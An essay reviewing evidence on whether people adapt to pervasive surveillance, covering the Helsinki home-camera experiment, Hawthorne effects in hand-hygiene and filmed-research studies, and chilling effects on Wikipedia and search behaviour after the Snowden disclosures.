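# Do people adapt to pervasive surveillance meant to protect them, and at what cost?

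## What the question asks and what "adapting" can mean

Some proposals for preventing catastrophe would have AI systems watch everyone, all the time. Such surveillance could stop a few people from causing mass death, but how much it would harm everyone else depends partly on whether they would get used to it. If their unease passed within months, the harm might be modest. It would be considerably greater if the unease lasted for life, or passed only because people had given up something they valued.

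Surveillance here means systematically watching or recording people in order to influence, protect or manage them. The sociologist David Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, also lists protection as a purpose, along with influence, management and direction. Gary Marx (2015), in *Surveillance Studies*, holds that surveillance is neither good nor bad in itself and that judging it depends on the context and on how the watchers behave.

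Benevolent surveillance is surveillance that is meant, or said to be meant, to benefit the people under it or everyone. People may not welcome it even when the aim is real. *Surveillance* (Peacock, Bruun and colleagues, 2023) describes doctors who brought a tuberculosis antibiotic to the Navajo population in Arizona in the 1950s. When patients missed doses, the staff began using random urine tests and radioactive devices that tracked pill-taking, often without telling patients what these were for. Patients came to distrust the doctors, and many feared that the urine tests would expose their ceremonial use of peyote, which the tribal council had banned. Asking for consent might have helped there, but a state that monitors its whole population cannot realistically get consent from each citizen, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* points out, so it tends to appeal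 to the greater good instead.

Critics of surveillance most often raise the harm of the chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful acts because someone may be watching or may punish them. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2025) gives the example of Chula Vista, California, where the police have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. Some residents support the programme, but others say they are afraid to use their own backyards, and one described persistent anxiety and lost sleep. Such accounts show that the effect happens to some people, but not how common it is or how long it lasts. Penney told Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that judges and policymakers have long suspected that it is temporary.

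### Five processes that look alike

Suppose a town puts up cameras, residents complain, and two years later nobody complains. At least five processes could explain the change, and residents lose much more in some than in others.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that continues unchanged. A person who puts on perfume, for example, soon stops smelling it. In *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (2015), a review of behavioural research, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein hold that concern about privacy also weakens this way, as long as the level of intrusion stays constant. If so, people should go back to their old behaviour in front of cameras that stay the same, but react again if the cameras are moved or microphones are added.

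Avoidance means moving private activity out of the watcher's view, so that distress falls while behaviour stays changed. In the conversation with Hendrix, Penney gives the example of an air passenger who notices a neighbour reading over their shoulder and changes seats. The passenger feels fine again and the neighbour sees nothing. To detect avoidance, a researcher has to look for the activity elsewhere, or restore privacy and see whether it returns. On Facebook, over 80% of profiles in the Carnegie Mellon University network showed a birthday publicly in 2005 and under 20% did in 2011, yet Acquisti and colleagues report that many users were meanwhile telling their friends more. A researcher who counted only public profiles could have concluded that people were simply sharing less.

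People can also stop objecting because it seems pointless, while still disliking the surveillance. This is resignation. Draper and Turow's *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019) defines the digital version as wanting control over what companies know about oneself and feeling unable to have it. *Data capitalism and the user* (2020), by Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini, describes a related attitude among German internet users, privacy cynicism, made up of uncertainty, powerlessness, mistrust and resignation. Draper added, in an interview on a University of Sydney site, that such powerlessness can discourage people from acting on privacy, alone or together. Counting protests therefore misses resignation. To detect it, researchers have to ask about concern separately from protest, or offer a protection that works and see who takes it. In one laboratory experiment that Acquisti and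 colleagues review, participants used their own credit cards to buy batteries or a sex toy online. Most ignored the shops' privacy policies and bought from the cheapest. When the search engine displayed each shop's level of privacy protection, most paid about 5% more for the better-protected purchase, so the first group's indifference had more to do with the options in front of them than with what they wanted.

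Learned safety looks like the most encouraging kind of adaptation. People worry less because they have learned from experience that the watcher does no harm. An employee might relax, for example, after finding that the manager never opens the door-entry log. In a Helsinki experiment with sensors in the home, residents who had accidentally walked naked past the equipment minded less about doing it again. Unlike habituation, learned safety depends on the watcher's record, so news of a leak or an abuse should undo it at once. In another study from the same review, undergraduates whose Facebook profiles had reached an unintended audience were far more likely to restrict them to friends.

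Preference change is the hardest to detect, because the person no longer wants what the surveillance took away. Someone who has always shared a bedroom may not miss having one alone. Philosophers call a preference that has shrunk to fit what is available an adaptive preference, and whether it should count in the surveillance's favour is a separate dispute. An experiment with shoppers at a mall, which Acquisti and colleagues also describe, shows that how much people value privacy can depend on whether they start with it. The researchers gave some shoppers a $10 gift card that nobody could trace and others a $12 card linked to their names, then let everyone swap. Of those who began with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who began with the traceable card gave up the extra $2 for anonymity. The experiment took one short encounter, so it is weak evidence about the effect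 of years of surveillance, but it does complicate the obvious test of removing a town's cameras to see whether behaviour changes. If nobody's behaviour changed, that could mean that preferences had shrunk, or that people had habituated long ago and were already behaving as they did before the cameras. Only a record of their earlier behaviour could distinguish the two. The researcher would also have to wait, since people who have privacy again may learn to value it again.

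People can be calm about surveillance because they haven't noticed it. Much present-day surveillance is dataveillance, the automated and continuous collection and analysis of the traces people leave online. *Digital whiplash* (2020) is a philosophical paper about how little of this the senses can pick up. People cannot get used to something they have never noticed, and they may react for the first time when they do notice it.

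### Three outcomes that can move at different speeds

Whether people adapt also depends on what one measures. One outcome is behaviour, which can change because people know they are being observed. Researchers call this reactivity, or the Hawthorne effect. Another outcome is felt well-being, which includes stress, unease and satisfaction with life. A third is social goods such as trust and dissent, which belong to a community and cannot be measured by any one person's mood.

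Research on noise at night shows how much such measures can differ even within one person. A review of sleep studies for the World Health Organization, *WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region*, found that sleepers react less on the last nights of a laboratory experiment than on the first, and that people who have lived with noise for years react less steeply than laboratory subjects. They still react, though, and the brain's brief arousals diminish much more than the responses of the involuntary nervous system. The reviewers regard those responses as a plausible route from long-term noise to heart disease. A sleeper could therefore sincerely report having got used to noise while their body still responded to it.

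Surveillance could have similarly split effects. A resident may feel comfortable and still never attend a demonstration. Penney argues that people often conform without being aware of it, in which case asking them how they feel would not reveal the change. Trust is even more vulnerable because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, people under constant observation cannot show others that they would have behaved well without it. Some lasting changes are welcome. Observation can make people more generous or law-abiding, and an operator who wants to prevent killings is counting on at least one effect to last.

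### What happens after other changes in life

Hedonic adaptation is the return of reported well-being towards its earlier level after a change in circumstances. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed the idea in 1971 and called it the hedonic treadmill. According to *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, they compared it to the way people gradually stop noticing a smell. If people adapted this way to every change, their unease about surveillance would fade too.

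It does not run for everything. The clearest comparison comes from Clark, Diener and colleagues, in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), who used twenty yearly rounds of a German survey, from 1984 to 2003, with over 130,000 observations. Each year the survey asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10. For unemployment the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

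life satisfaction = the person's own fixed level + controls + θ₀U₀ + θ₁U₁ + … + θ₅U₅ + error

U₀ equals 1 if the person is in the first year of unemployment and 0 otherwise, U₁ does the same for the second year, and so on up to U₅, which covers five years or more. Because each person has their own fixed level, the equation compares each person with themselves over time. All the θs would be about equally negative if people didn't adapt, while the later ones would be indistinguishable from zero if they adapted completely.

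The estimated effect of unemployment on men was −0.76 in the first year (θ₀), −0.78 in the second (θ₁) and −0.85 in the fifth. After five years or more it was still −0.52. For women, the estimate went from −0.53 in the first year to −0.15 after five years or more. The latter was not statistically significant, though few women in the sample had been unemployed that long. For marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and layoff, the data were consistent with complete adaptation. Widowhood had the sharpest immediate effect of the six events, and most of it was gone after two years. However, *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* cites work estimating that recovery from a spouse's death takes about seven years and may be incomplete even then.

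Disability resembles unemployment more than widowhood. Richard Lucas followed people in two national panels, one German with over 39,000 members and one British with 27,000, and found that people who became disabled only partly regained their earlier happiness, according to The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability*. The effect of a bad condition can also outlast the condition itself. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), a fifteen-year study of more than 24,000 Germans, found that people who lost their jobs did not, on average, fully regain their former satisfaction even after finding new ones. People also adapt at different rates, according to the survey of the theory in *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026), so averages hide a lot of variation.

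None of these studies concerned surveillance, so we have to compare it with the conditions they did cover. The harm from losing a job faded, but the harm from being unemployed persisted. Worldwide monitoring would also be a lasting condition, which suggests that people would not adapt to it. However, this pattern doesn't always hold, because marriage is a lasting condition too and its benefit faded.

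Aircraft noise may be the closest parallel, because it is continuous, it comes from outside, and residents have little say in it. Around Burbank Airport in California, runway repairs changed the noise over several neighbourhoods during four months, and *Community sensitivity to changes in aircraft noise exposure* reports that annoyance closely tracked the noise as it rose and fell. Near Hanoi's airport, however, *Effects of Changes in Acoustic and Non-Acoustic Factors on Public Health* (2020) found that annoyance at first rose even where noise had fallen, and that this excess disappeared in later surveys. People seem to have reacted partly to the upheaval and partly to the noise itself, and the reaction to the upheaval faded. Better sound insulation may also have reduced the annoyance. A new surveillance system could likewise cause an early outcry that fades, leaving a lower, steadier discomfort.

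### Why fading is hard to measure

Much of the older evidence for adaptation came from comparing different people at a single moment. Several such studies found that people with paralysed legs were not much less happy than others. Clark and colleagues point out that they may have been unusually happy before their accidents, since outgoing people do more things that risk spinal injury. The Incidental Economist adds that the most cited studies had fewer than 150 participants, and that those who agreed to an interview may have been more outgoing than those who did not. This problem is worse in a study of cameras in the home, because the people who would hate the cameras most never sign up.

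Drop-outs bias the result in the same direction. Suppose ten households rate their distress from 0 to 10, seven of them at 2 and three at 8. The average is 3.8. If the three more distressed households leave, the average falls to 2.0 even though nobody has adapted. Following the same people over time avoids this error, but even Clark and colleagues could only guess what happened to the people who dropped out of their survey.

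A researcher also needs people outside the surveillance for comparison, and a system that covers everyone leaves none. Other changes then become easy to mistake for adaptation. Between 2009 and 2010, the share of Carnegie Mellon Facebook profiles that publicly showed the user's high school roughly doubled because Facebook had changed the default visibility of that field. Birthdays, whose default stayed the same, showed no such jump. Without that comparison, the effect of the new default would have been hard to distinguish from students growing more relaxed about privacy.

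Finally, the baseline can move. German men who were going to lose their jobs were already 0.27 points less satisfied in the year before it happened, so a study that began in that year would have understated the loss. Similarly, a surveillance programme announced long in advance could make people less satisfied before the first camera goes up. Over a longer period, people's sense of what is normal also shifts, so a resident who answers "about average" may mean a different average than they did ten years earlier. Someone born after the cameras went up has no earlier behaviour to return to, so a before-and-after comparison is impossible for them.

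## Filmed at home for a year, and filmed for research

Few researchers have followed the same people through months of surveillance. The main attempt is the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, which Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012) reported in *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*. They installed video cameras with microphones in ten Finnish households and logged the residents' use of computers, wireless networks, smartphones, televisions, DVD players and customer cards. Twelve people took part, seven men and five women. Most were in their twenties and half were students, according to a later CNN article. Participants filled in a questionnaire every month and gave interviews after six and twelve months. The 2012 paper covers the first six months.

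All but one of the participants felt annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger about the surveillance, according to the university's summary, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance*. On a standardised scale, though, no effect reached the severity of depression or alcoholism. They minded most that the cameras could catch them naked or having sex, and that they could no longer be alone in their own homes. To the researchers' surprise, the computer logging bothered participants as much as the cameras did. Oulasvirta attributed this to the loss of anonymity in their conversations, since much of people's social life now takes place through computers.

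They also worried about who might see the recordings, and least wanted them to reach the authorities, their friends or their employers. Some feared that somebody would edit the footage to misrepresent them. People outside this group of twelve Finns have similar worries. *Living in a Glass House* surveyed 475 people about things they do at home that they would not want recorded, such as nose-picking.

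### Did they get used to it?

After about three months the participants' privacy concerns levelled off, and ten of the twelve said they had become accustomed to the lack of privacy. CNN wrote that most had "simply got used to it" and that privacy "may not be so valuable after all". The researchers gave this popular reading some support. Oulasvirta told CNN that even the participants who were most critical at first eventually adjusted, and the paper's abstract describes people gradually getting used to surveillance even if they oppose it.

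However, the researchers attribute the plateau to participants controlling what the system could record, which all but one of them started to do. Some hid activities from the sensors or took them outside the home, and some gave up a favourite activity altogether. Some went to internet cafés to keep their searches out of the log. Oulasvirta said that the new habits "made the home fragile", because any unexpected social event could call them into question or make them impossible. For example, a resident who avoids the camera by undressing in the one corner it misses would lose that option if a guest came to stay and slept there, while a resident who no longer cared about the camera could undress somewhere else.

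Avoidance therefore explains the plateau better than habituation. If the cameras had stopped bothering people, their old habits should have returned, but the researchers saw new ones.

Some of the easing may still have been genuine. The residents who minded less about walking naked past the equipment after doing so by accident seem to have learned that nothing bad came of it. Oulasvirta and colleagues also found that telling people who was watching and why could make the surveillance seem less threatening. Both observations fit learned safety, which would develop more easily with an operator whom people know and have reason to trust.

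A plateau means only that concern stopped changing, possibly well above the level these people would have had without cameras. One household left the study at six months, about three months after concern in the group had levelled off, because its members found the breach of privacy and anonymity unbearable. Their distress had evidently not settled, and a group trend in such a small study can easily hide one household like that.

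Recruitment probably made adaptation look easier than it is, since all twelve participants had answered an internet advertisement. The study also had no unwatched households for comparison. Participants coped mainly by going out, and it is hard to say whether their concern would have levelled off if cafés had been under the same surveillance as their living rooms.

Nancy Wells, an environmental psychologist at Cornell University, expected a slower kind of harm. She told CNN that people who cannot control who sees them may withdraw from others, as some people do in crowded housing, and that uncertainty about whether anyone is watching could erode mental health over time. These predictions rest on analogy, and the Helsinki researchers found nothing so severe, though their volunteers knew exactly who was watching.

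### Cameras with an off switch

Most people who have cameras at home chose them. For *Surveillance On/Off*, Mäkinen (2016) interviewed thirteen people in Finland who had installed security systems in their homes or country houses. Many said they would no longer want to be without one. When a 59-year-old woman's camera was off for some time, it bothered her not to know what was going on at home, which she had never thought about before she owned it.

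The same woman unplugged the camera whenever she was at home, because she had a "nasty feeling" that someone could hack into it and follow her. So getting used to watching her home had not made her comfortable with being watched in it. Several other owners switched their systems off when they were at home. A 36-year-old father said he always felt that the camera was watching him, and had asked the supplier for an easier way to turn it off. Visitors were uneasy too, and one owner had to assure guests that the cameras were off before they would use the sauna.

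Other owners forgot about the cameras. One couple were sitting on their sofa when they suddenly remembered that a camera was pointing at them, and they could not tell whether it was filming. That sounds like habituation, but it also shows how quickly awareness can return. Mäkinen interviewed each owner only once, so her interviews cannot show how their feelings changed over time. She also points out that people who install such systems are likely to favour surveillance already.

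Domestic workers cannot turn off the cameras in the homes where they work. For those in Britain who took part in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), the possibility of being watched influenced what they did even when nobody else was in sight. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), which compared workers' situations in 2022 and 2025, describes them as losing their earlier ways of opting out and turning to "performative adaptation rather than genuine privacy".

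### People filmed for research

Researchers often film people for reasons that have nothing to do with surveillance, and some of them ask afterwards whether the camera made a difference. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, gathered 28 such studies, published between 1984 and 2022, with 2,586 participants in all. Many took place in clinics and hospitals. The studies asked three questions often enough for the reviewers to pool the answers:

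| What participants reported | Pooled share | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| They noticed the camera | 48% | 22 to 75% | 99% |
| They had concerns about it | 19% | 6 to 32% | 98% |
| They changed their behaviour because of it | 15% | 8 to 23% | 96% |

I² is the share of the variation between studies that chance doesn't explain. The last row combines nine studies and has an I² of 96%, so almost all the disagreement among them comes from real differences in people, settings or methods. The 15% is therefore an average over very different situations. The interval of 8 to 23% is the uncertainty in that average, and the figure for a particular camera in a particular place could easily fall outside it.

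These percentages also rest on what people said about themselves. Only two studies measured both whether participants noticed the camera and whether they changed their behaviour. In one, which relied on participants' own reports, 80% of those who noticed the camera said they had changed. In the other, researchers coded everything that happened on the recordings and found a change in only 9.8% of those who noticed. Two studies are too few to show how much of the gap is due to the method.

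When researchers measured behaviour directly, they got mixed results. Filming seemed to affect how long doctors took over part of a colonoscopy and how fast people completed a visual search task, but not how many mistakes staff made in putting on protective equipment. Two studies of handwashing disagreed. Herath and colleagues list a study of eye-blinking among those in which people did not react to the camera, but according to its title, people blinked differently once they knew that someone was counting their blinks. This fits the reviewers' own point that people react most when they know what the researcher is looking for. People under surveillance often have a fair idea of what the operator is looking for, so they may change that behaviour and little else.

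Six of the 28 studies directly address adaptation. In all six, participants became more comfortable, or reacted less, the longer they spent in front of the camera. They included teenage drivers with recording equipment in their cars and health workers filmed while they cleaned their hands. But the evidence in every case is survey answers or individual comments, such as participants saying they forgot the camera was there. People who have forgotten a camera are probably no longer performing for it, but they may still keep a habit they formed while they were thinking about it, as the Helsinki residents did. Asking how comfortable they felt would not reveal that habit.

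Herath and colleagues gave the studies they reviewed between one and six stars out of nine for freedom from bias. They also suggest that people react much less to cameras than to human observers, since about 42% change their behaviour in front of an observer, compared with 15% for cameras. They rightly advise caution about this comparison, because the 42% comes from objective measures such as handwashing, while the 15% comes from self-report.

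A bigger obstacle to applying these numbers to surveillance by a state or an employer is that the participants had mostly agreed to be in a study, and the researchers filming them had little reason or power to punish them. Chilling effects depend on fear of consequences. If 15% of people change their behaviour when almost nothing is at stake, the figure could be far higher when a recording might get them fired or investigated by the police.

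### How long people react to an observer

Handwashing in hospitals provides firmer evidence because researchers can count it secretly. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compared records from open and secret observers at a teaching hospital over fifteen months, using 3,047 pairs of observations matched by occupation, department, time and location. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions that called for it when they were watched openly, and on 55% when they were watched secretly. The difference was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians. Most of the open observers were nurses and most of the secret ones were medical students, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of observers.

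A gap of 23 points across fifteen months would be surprising if staff had stopped reacting after the first few weeks. But it doesn't show that people never adapt to observation, because an inspector who visits the ward now and then gives staff little chance to get used to being watched. Handwashing studies may therefore be better evidence about spot checks than about a permanent camera.

People can also take a while to react to being watched. In the trial reported in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs on Health Care Worker*, secret observers kept each session to fifteen minutes because earlier work had found that hand hygiene tends to rise once observers have been on a unit for about that long, perhaps because staff begin to suspect why the observers are there. A study that compared only the first minutes with the next hour could therefore find that people react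 more over time.

Harvey (2018) argues in *Observe Before You Leap* that people react less the longer or the more often someone observes them. He discusses an experiment in which P. V. Ram and colleagues hid motion sensors in bars of soap and found 35% more handwashing in homes when an observer was present. Ram's team concluded that such observation may not be a valid way to measure handwashing. Harvey objects that they visited each household only once, and might have seen something different if they had kept returning until the family was used to them. His criticism is reasonable, but he is guessing what the extra visits would have shown.

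His own research on mosquito nets in the Peruvian Amazon supports the narrower claim that people can respond to a visitor all night without changing the behaviour the visitor came to study. Observers spent one night in each of 60 households and recorded 339 reactions to their presence, counting any interaction with the family. Only two involved protection against mosquitoes. But sleeping under a net is not very private, and the families had little reason to hide how they did it.

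Other researchers have looked for fading and found no change, which is harder to interpret than it seems. In *Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method* (2011), Ballermann, Shaw and colleagues followed staff in two Canadian intensive-care units for 90 minutes at a time. They reasoned that staff who felt judged would avoid socialising at first and relax later. But staff spent about the same share of their time socialising in the first one, five and ten minutes as in the whole session, and the researchers took this as evidence against a Hawthorne effect.

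They also admit that the test works only if the effect fades. Suppose nurses normally spend 6% of their time chatting, but only 3% whenever someone is watching. The comparison would show 3% at the start and 3% overall, as if the observer had made no difference. Only 40% of the nurses had agreed to take part, compared with 91% of the senior doctors, so the nurses who felt most uneasy may not be in the data.

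*How we browse* (2021) has the same difficulty. The researchers recorded people's web browsing for two weeks and compared the first week with the second, expecting any effect of being observed to wear off. Only 2 of 31 participants said that they had changed their behaviour, and the browsing records also suggested little change. But the researchers had no records from before the participants installed the software, so they couldn't distinguish someone who avoided certain sites for the full two weeks from someone who never visited them anyway.

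People may react less to machines than to human observers. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, an expert review, cites a study in which adherence was three times as high under direct observation as an automated system recorded. In the intensive-care unit described in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method*, staff had used dispensers that counted each use over Wi-Fi for several months before the study began. Ten observation periods within five weeks were still enough to produce a statistically significant result. If staff had stopped thinking about the dispensers but still reacted to people, automated surveillance may cause less stress than some fear, but it may also deter people less than its operators want.

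None of these studies shows how many weeks or months a reaction lasts, and calendar time may be the wrong measure. According to *Healthcare professionals’ experiences of being observed regarding hygiene routines*, the size and even the direction of the change depend on how long, in total, a person is aware of being observed. Someone could live next to a camera for a year and think about it for only a few hours. Someone reminded of the camera daily would accumulate far more awareness in a month, and it is not obvious who would adapt first.

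### An effect that people do not notice

People can at least partly control whether they wash their hands or where they undress. In *Big brother*, Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024) instead looked for an involuntary effect of being watched on how quickly people become aware of a face.

The experiment used a technique called continuous flash suppression. Each student looked through mirrors that sent a different picture to each eye. One eye saw a flickering coloured pattern, and the other saw a photograph of a face to the left or right of centre. The pattern kept the face out of awareness for a few seconds. As the pattern faded, the student pressed a key to show which side the face was on, and the delay measured how long the face had taken to reach awareness. Before starting, the watched students consented to monitoring and saw a live video feed of the booth. They then worked with cameras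 pointing at their body, face and hand. The control students did the same task without cameras. The paper's abstract lists 24 watched students and 30 controls, but its methods section gives the reverse.

The watched students took 3.02 seconds on average to locate the faces, and the controls took 3.79. The watched students were faster both when the face looked straight at them and when it looked away. None of them thought the cameras had affected their performance. Most rated the feeling of being watched as mild, and their anxiety scores did not rise. If the finding is right, surveillance can change how people see even when they sincerely report that it does nothing to them.

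Seymour and colleagues repeated the task with 42 new participants, using striped patterns instead of faces, to check that the watched students were not simply trying harder. The watched group took 3.81 seconds and the controls 3.86, and the researchers conclude that surveillance speeds up the perception of faces in particular. The evidence that the effect is specific to faces is weak, because the confidence interval for the difference with stripes ran from −0.88 to 0.98 seconds. That range does not rule out an effect as large as the 0.77 seconds they found with faces.

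Seymour and colleagues also write that people "quickly become normalized to being monitored", citing two studies, one of them the Helsinki experiment. But adaptation in that experiment took about three months to plateau, and its questionnaires and interviews would have missed any change that participants could not feel.

Their own experiment cannot show whether the effect fades, because each student was tested in a single session. Students might have detected things faster only because the cameras were unfamiliar, in which case the effect could disappear by the third visit, or it might last as long as people believe someone is watching. To find out, researchers would have to test the same students repeatedly over several weeks. They would also need a control group tested just as often without cameras, because people get faster at such tasks with practice. If the control group caught up, the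 effect of the cameras could seem to be wearing off.

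## Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

Unlike the volunteers in the camera studies, who had agreed to take part and knew when the recording started, most internet users learned from the news that they were under surveillance. On 6 June 2013 *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). As Penney recounts in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting emails, chat logs and other material from nine American internet companies, and XKEYSCORE, a tool for searching "nearly everything a user does on the internet".

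The surveillance programmes were already running when the public learned about them in June 2013. Internet users also had no say in when the news broke, so the disclosures created a natural experiment in which researchers could compare what people read and searched for before and after. This comparison measures the effect of learning about the surveillance, which may be smaller than the surveillance's whole effect. For example, someone who had suspected the NSA for years and already avoided certain searches would behave the same in May as in July.

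### How an interrupted time series works

The usual method for such an event is an interrupted time series. A researcher counts something at regular intervals, fits one straight line to the counts before the event and another to the counts after it, and compares the two. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, applied it to monthly views of Wikipedia articles, with this equation:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × postslope + error

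Yₜ is the number of views in month t, β₀ is the level at the start, and β₁ is the monthly growth before the event. "Intervention" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the immediate jump or drop. "Postslope" is 0 before the event and then counts the months since, so β₃ is the change in the trend.

Suppose monthly views of some articles are rising by 1,000 each month when a scandal cuts them by 20,000. If β₃ is zero, views keep rising by 1,000 a month and pass their old level after 20 months, but they remain 20,000 below where they would have been. If β₃ is +2,000, views rise by 3,000 a month and catch up with their old trend after ten months, which is the pattern habituation would produce. If β₃ is negative, the gap widens.

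All of this assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the event. Researchers therefore also look at similar series that the event should not have affected.

### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

Penney chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords on a list the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The topics ranged from "dirty bomb" and "car bomb" to "Pakistan" and "recruitment". People viewed the articles over 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate the topics from 1 to 5. They thought reading about the topics was unlikely to cause trouble with the government (1.95 on average), but were somewhat more inclined to avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring people online (2.62).

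Average monthly views fell 19%, from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards. This comparison ignores the growth in views before June, which the regressions take into account. The table gives Penney's main estimates in views per month, with an asterisk marking those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Articles | Trend before (β₁) | Immediate change (β₂) | Change of trend (β₃) |
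|---|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | +47,038* | −995,085* | −35,518 |
| The same without "Hamas" | +41,421* | −693,617* | −67,513* |
| 30 that raters found most sensitive | +26,130* | −225,867* | −38,160* |
| 23 on domestic security | +3,090 | −90,921* | −7,023 |
| 34 on infrastructure | −11,080* | −12,721 | +2,432 |

With all 48 articles included, the immediate drop was about a third of May's views, and the trend did not change significantly. But the article on Hamas distorted this result. It usually drew about 72,000 views a month, but it drew 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.22 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. July 2014 was the second-to-last month of the study, so the spike raised the end of the trend line for the months after the disclosures. Without that article, the immediate drop was 24%, and monthly views grew by 41,421 a month before the disclosures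 and fell by 26,092 a month after them.

Leaving the article out was reasonable, since people may look up a war whatever they think of the NSA. Penney suggests that readers may have wanted to understand the conflict enough to set aside their worries, or that the war brought in readers who had none. Still, the evidence that the effect kept growing depends on removing one article out of 48. The evidence that readers did not quickly get used to the surveillance is stronger, because β₃ is negative in both versions. Monthly figures from Reuters, quoted in Common Dreams (2016), suggest that views eventually levelled off. They fell from about 3.0 million to 2.2 million within two months, later dipped below 2.0 million, and stabilised below 2.5 million by the fourteenth month.

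It is harder to say how much of the immediate drop was due to fear of surveillance. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in June 2013, which could account for all but some 10 percentage points of the drop for the terrorism articles. Views of the infrastructure articles, such as "Bridge" and "Airport", barely changed, but views of those on domestic security, which included the CIA and the border patrol, fell by 19%. Penney describes this 19% drop as statistically insignificant, although his appendix gives it a p-value of 0.010. After he corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, it shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while the drop for the 30 sensitive terrorism articles stayed at 25%. That contrast supports a chilling effect, but he fitted a separate equation to each group and did not test directly whether the groups differed.

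Jeff Guo suggested in a *Washington Post* article, reposted by Strategic Study India (2016), that months of news about the NSA might instead have distracted people from their earlier curiosity about terrorism. This could account for a sudden drop, but readers should then have come back as the story faded. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would make the earlier trend too steep and the later shortfall too large.

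Fear is also a slightly odd explanation for the declining trend. Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* reports that Google searches about the NSA soared after the first stories, then fell to about a fifth of their peak, roughly twice the level before the disclosures. It isn't obvious why people would grow more afraid each month while thinking about the NSA less. They may have kept a habit they formed at the height of the news, as the Helsinki residents did, but a habit would produce a steady gap, not a widening one. A gradual loss of interest in al-Qaeda and the Taliban could explain the decline just as well. The sudden drop is therefore better evidence of a chilling effect than the decline that followed.

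### Searches, search engines and privacy tools

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had already looked for the same effect in Google searches. They collected data on 282 search terms in eleven countries, later expanded to 41 countries, and independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. Tucker explained in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* that US searches for terms that raters thought might get someone into trouble with the government fell by about 5%. In America's ten largest trading partners, people also searched less for personal terms such as "eating disorder".

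Some news reports took this to mean that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, a claim that StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration". The blog also pointed out that searches in other privacy-sensitive categories had fallen by a similar amount. Either something other than fear of the government caused the drop, or people also did not want the NSA to see their embarrassing searches. A revised version of the paper, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), reports that in the United States the fall was mainly in searches that might get people in trouble with the government.

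Google publishes each term's share of all searches, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, rather than raw counts, so a term can appear to decline because people are searching more for other things. Penney notes that Marthews and Tucker's data also stopped in mid-December 2013. Six months of data is enough to show that the effect outlasted the first headlines, but not enough to show whether it lasted for years.

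Some people switched search engines. Within weeks of the first stories, Lever (2013) reported in *'Privacy' search engines see jump after NSA row* a surge in use of DuckDuckGo, which does not store users' internet addresses or build profiles of them. Google's market share had not noticeably fallen. Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo (2020) found in *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations* that the rise in DuckDuckGo use lasted.

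Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, came to a very different conclusion. He followed American internet users for 30 weeks after the first stories and compared their behaviour with the three weeks before. His data covered searches on Microsoft's search engine Bing, visits to web pages, browser settings, and the use of two tools for browsing anonymously, Tor and Anonymox. He found a brief rise in interest and very little lasting change:

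- Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23% but were back to their earlier level by the second week. Views of the article on surveillance rose by 75% and took until the fifth.
- American use of Tor rose by up to 10%, but only in weeks three to five, and by at most 15,000 people. Anonymox was already growing fast and gained nothing extra.
- Slightly more people opened the privacy settings in Internet Explorer, by up to 2.8 percentage points.
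- Visits to Microsoft's privacy policy did stay higher throughout, though Preibusch could not rule out a seasonal effect.

The press was still covering Snowden in week 30, when the daily share of new web documents that mentioned him was 18 times what it had been on 6 June. People's interest in privacy faded while the reminders continued, which looks more like habituation than forgetting. But Preibusch suggests another reason, which is that someone who wants background on surveillance may need to look it up only once. People could also still react to something new. Searches for "privacy" rose further above their usual level in weeks 19 and 28, when Facebook and Google were removing privacy features, than they had after Snowden's leaks.

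### Why the results differ

Preibusch counted people who were looking for information or protection, while Penney, like Marthews and Tucker, counted people who might be avoiding a topic. The same person can do both. A reader might look up PRISM in June, decide that nothing can be done about it, and still hesitate to open the article on dirty bombs a year later. That reader could fairly be described as resigned, but Preibusch would record fading interest and Penney a lasting chilling effect.

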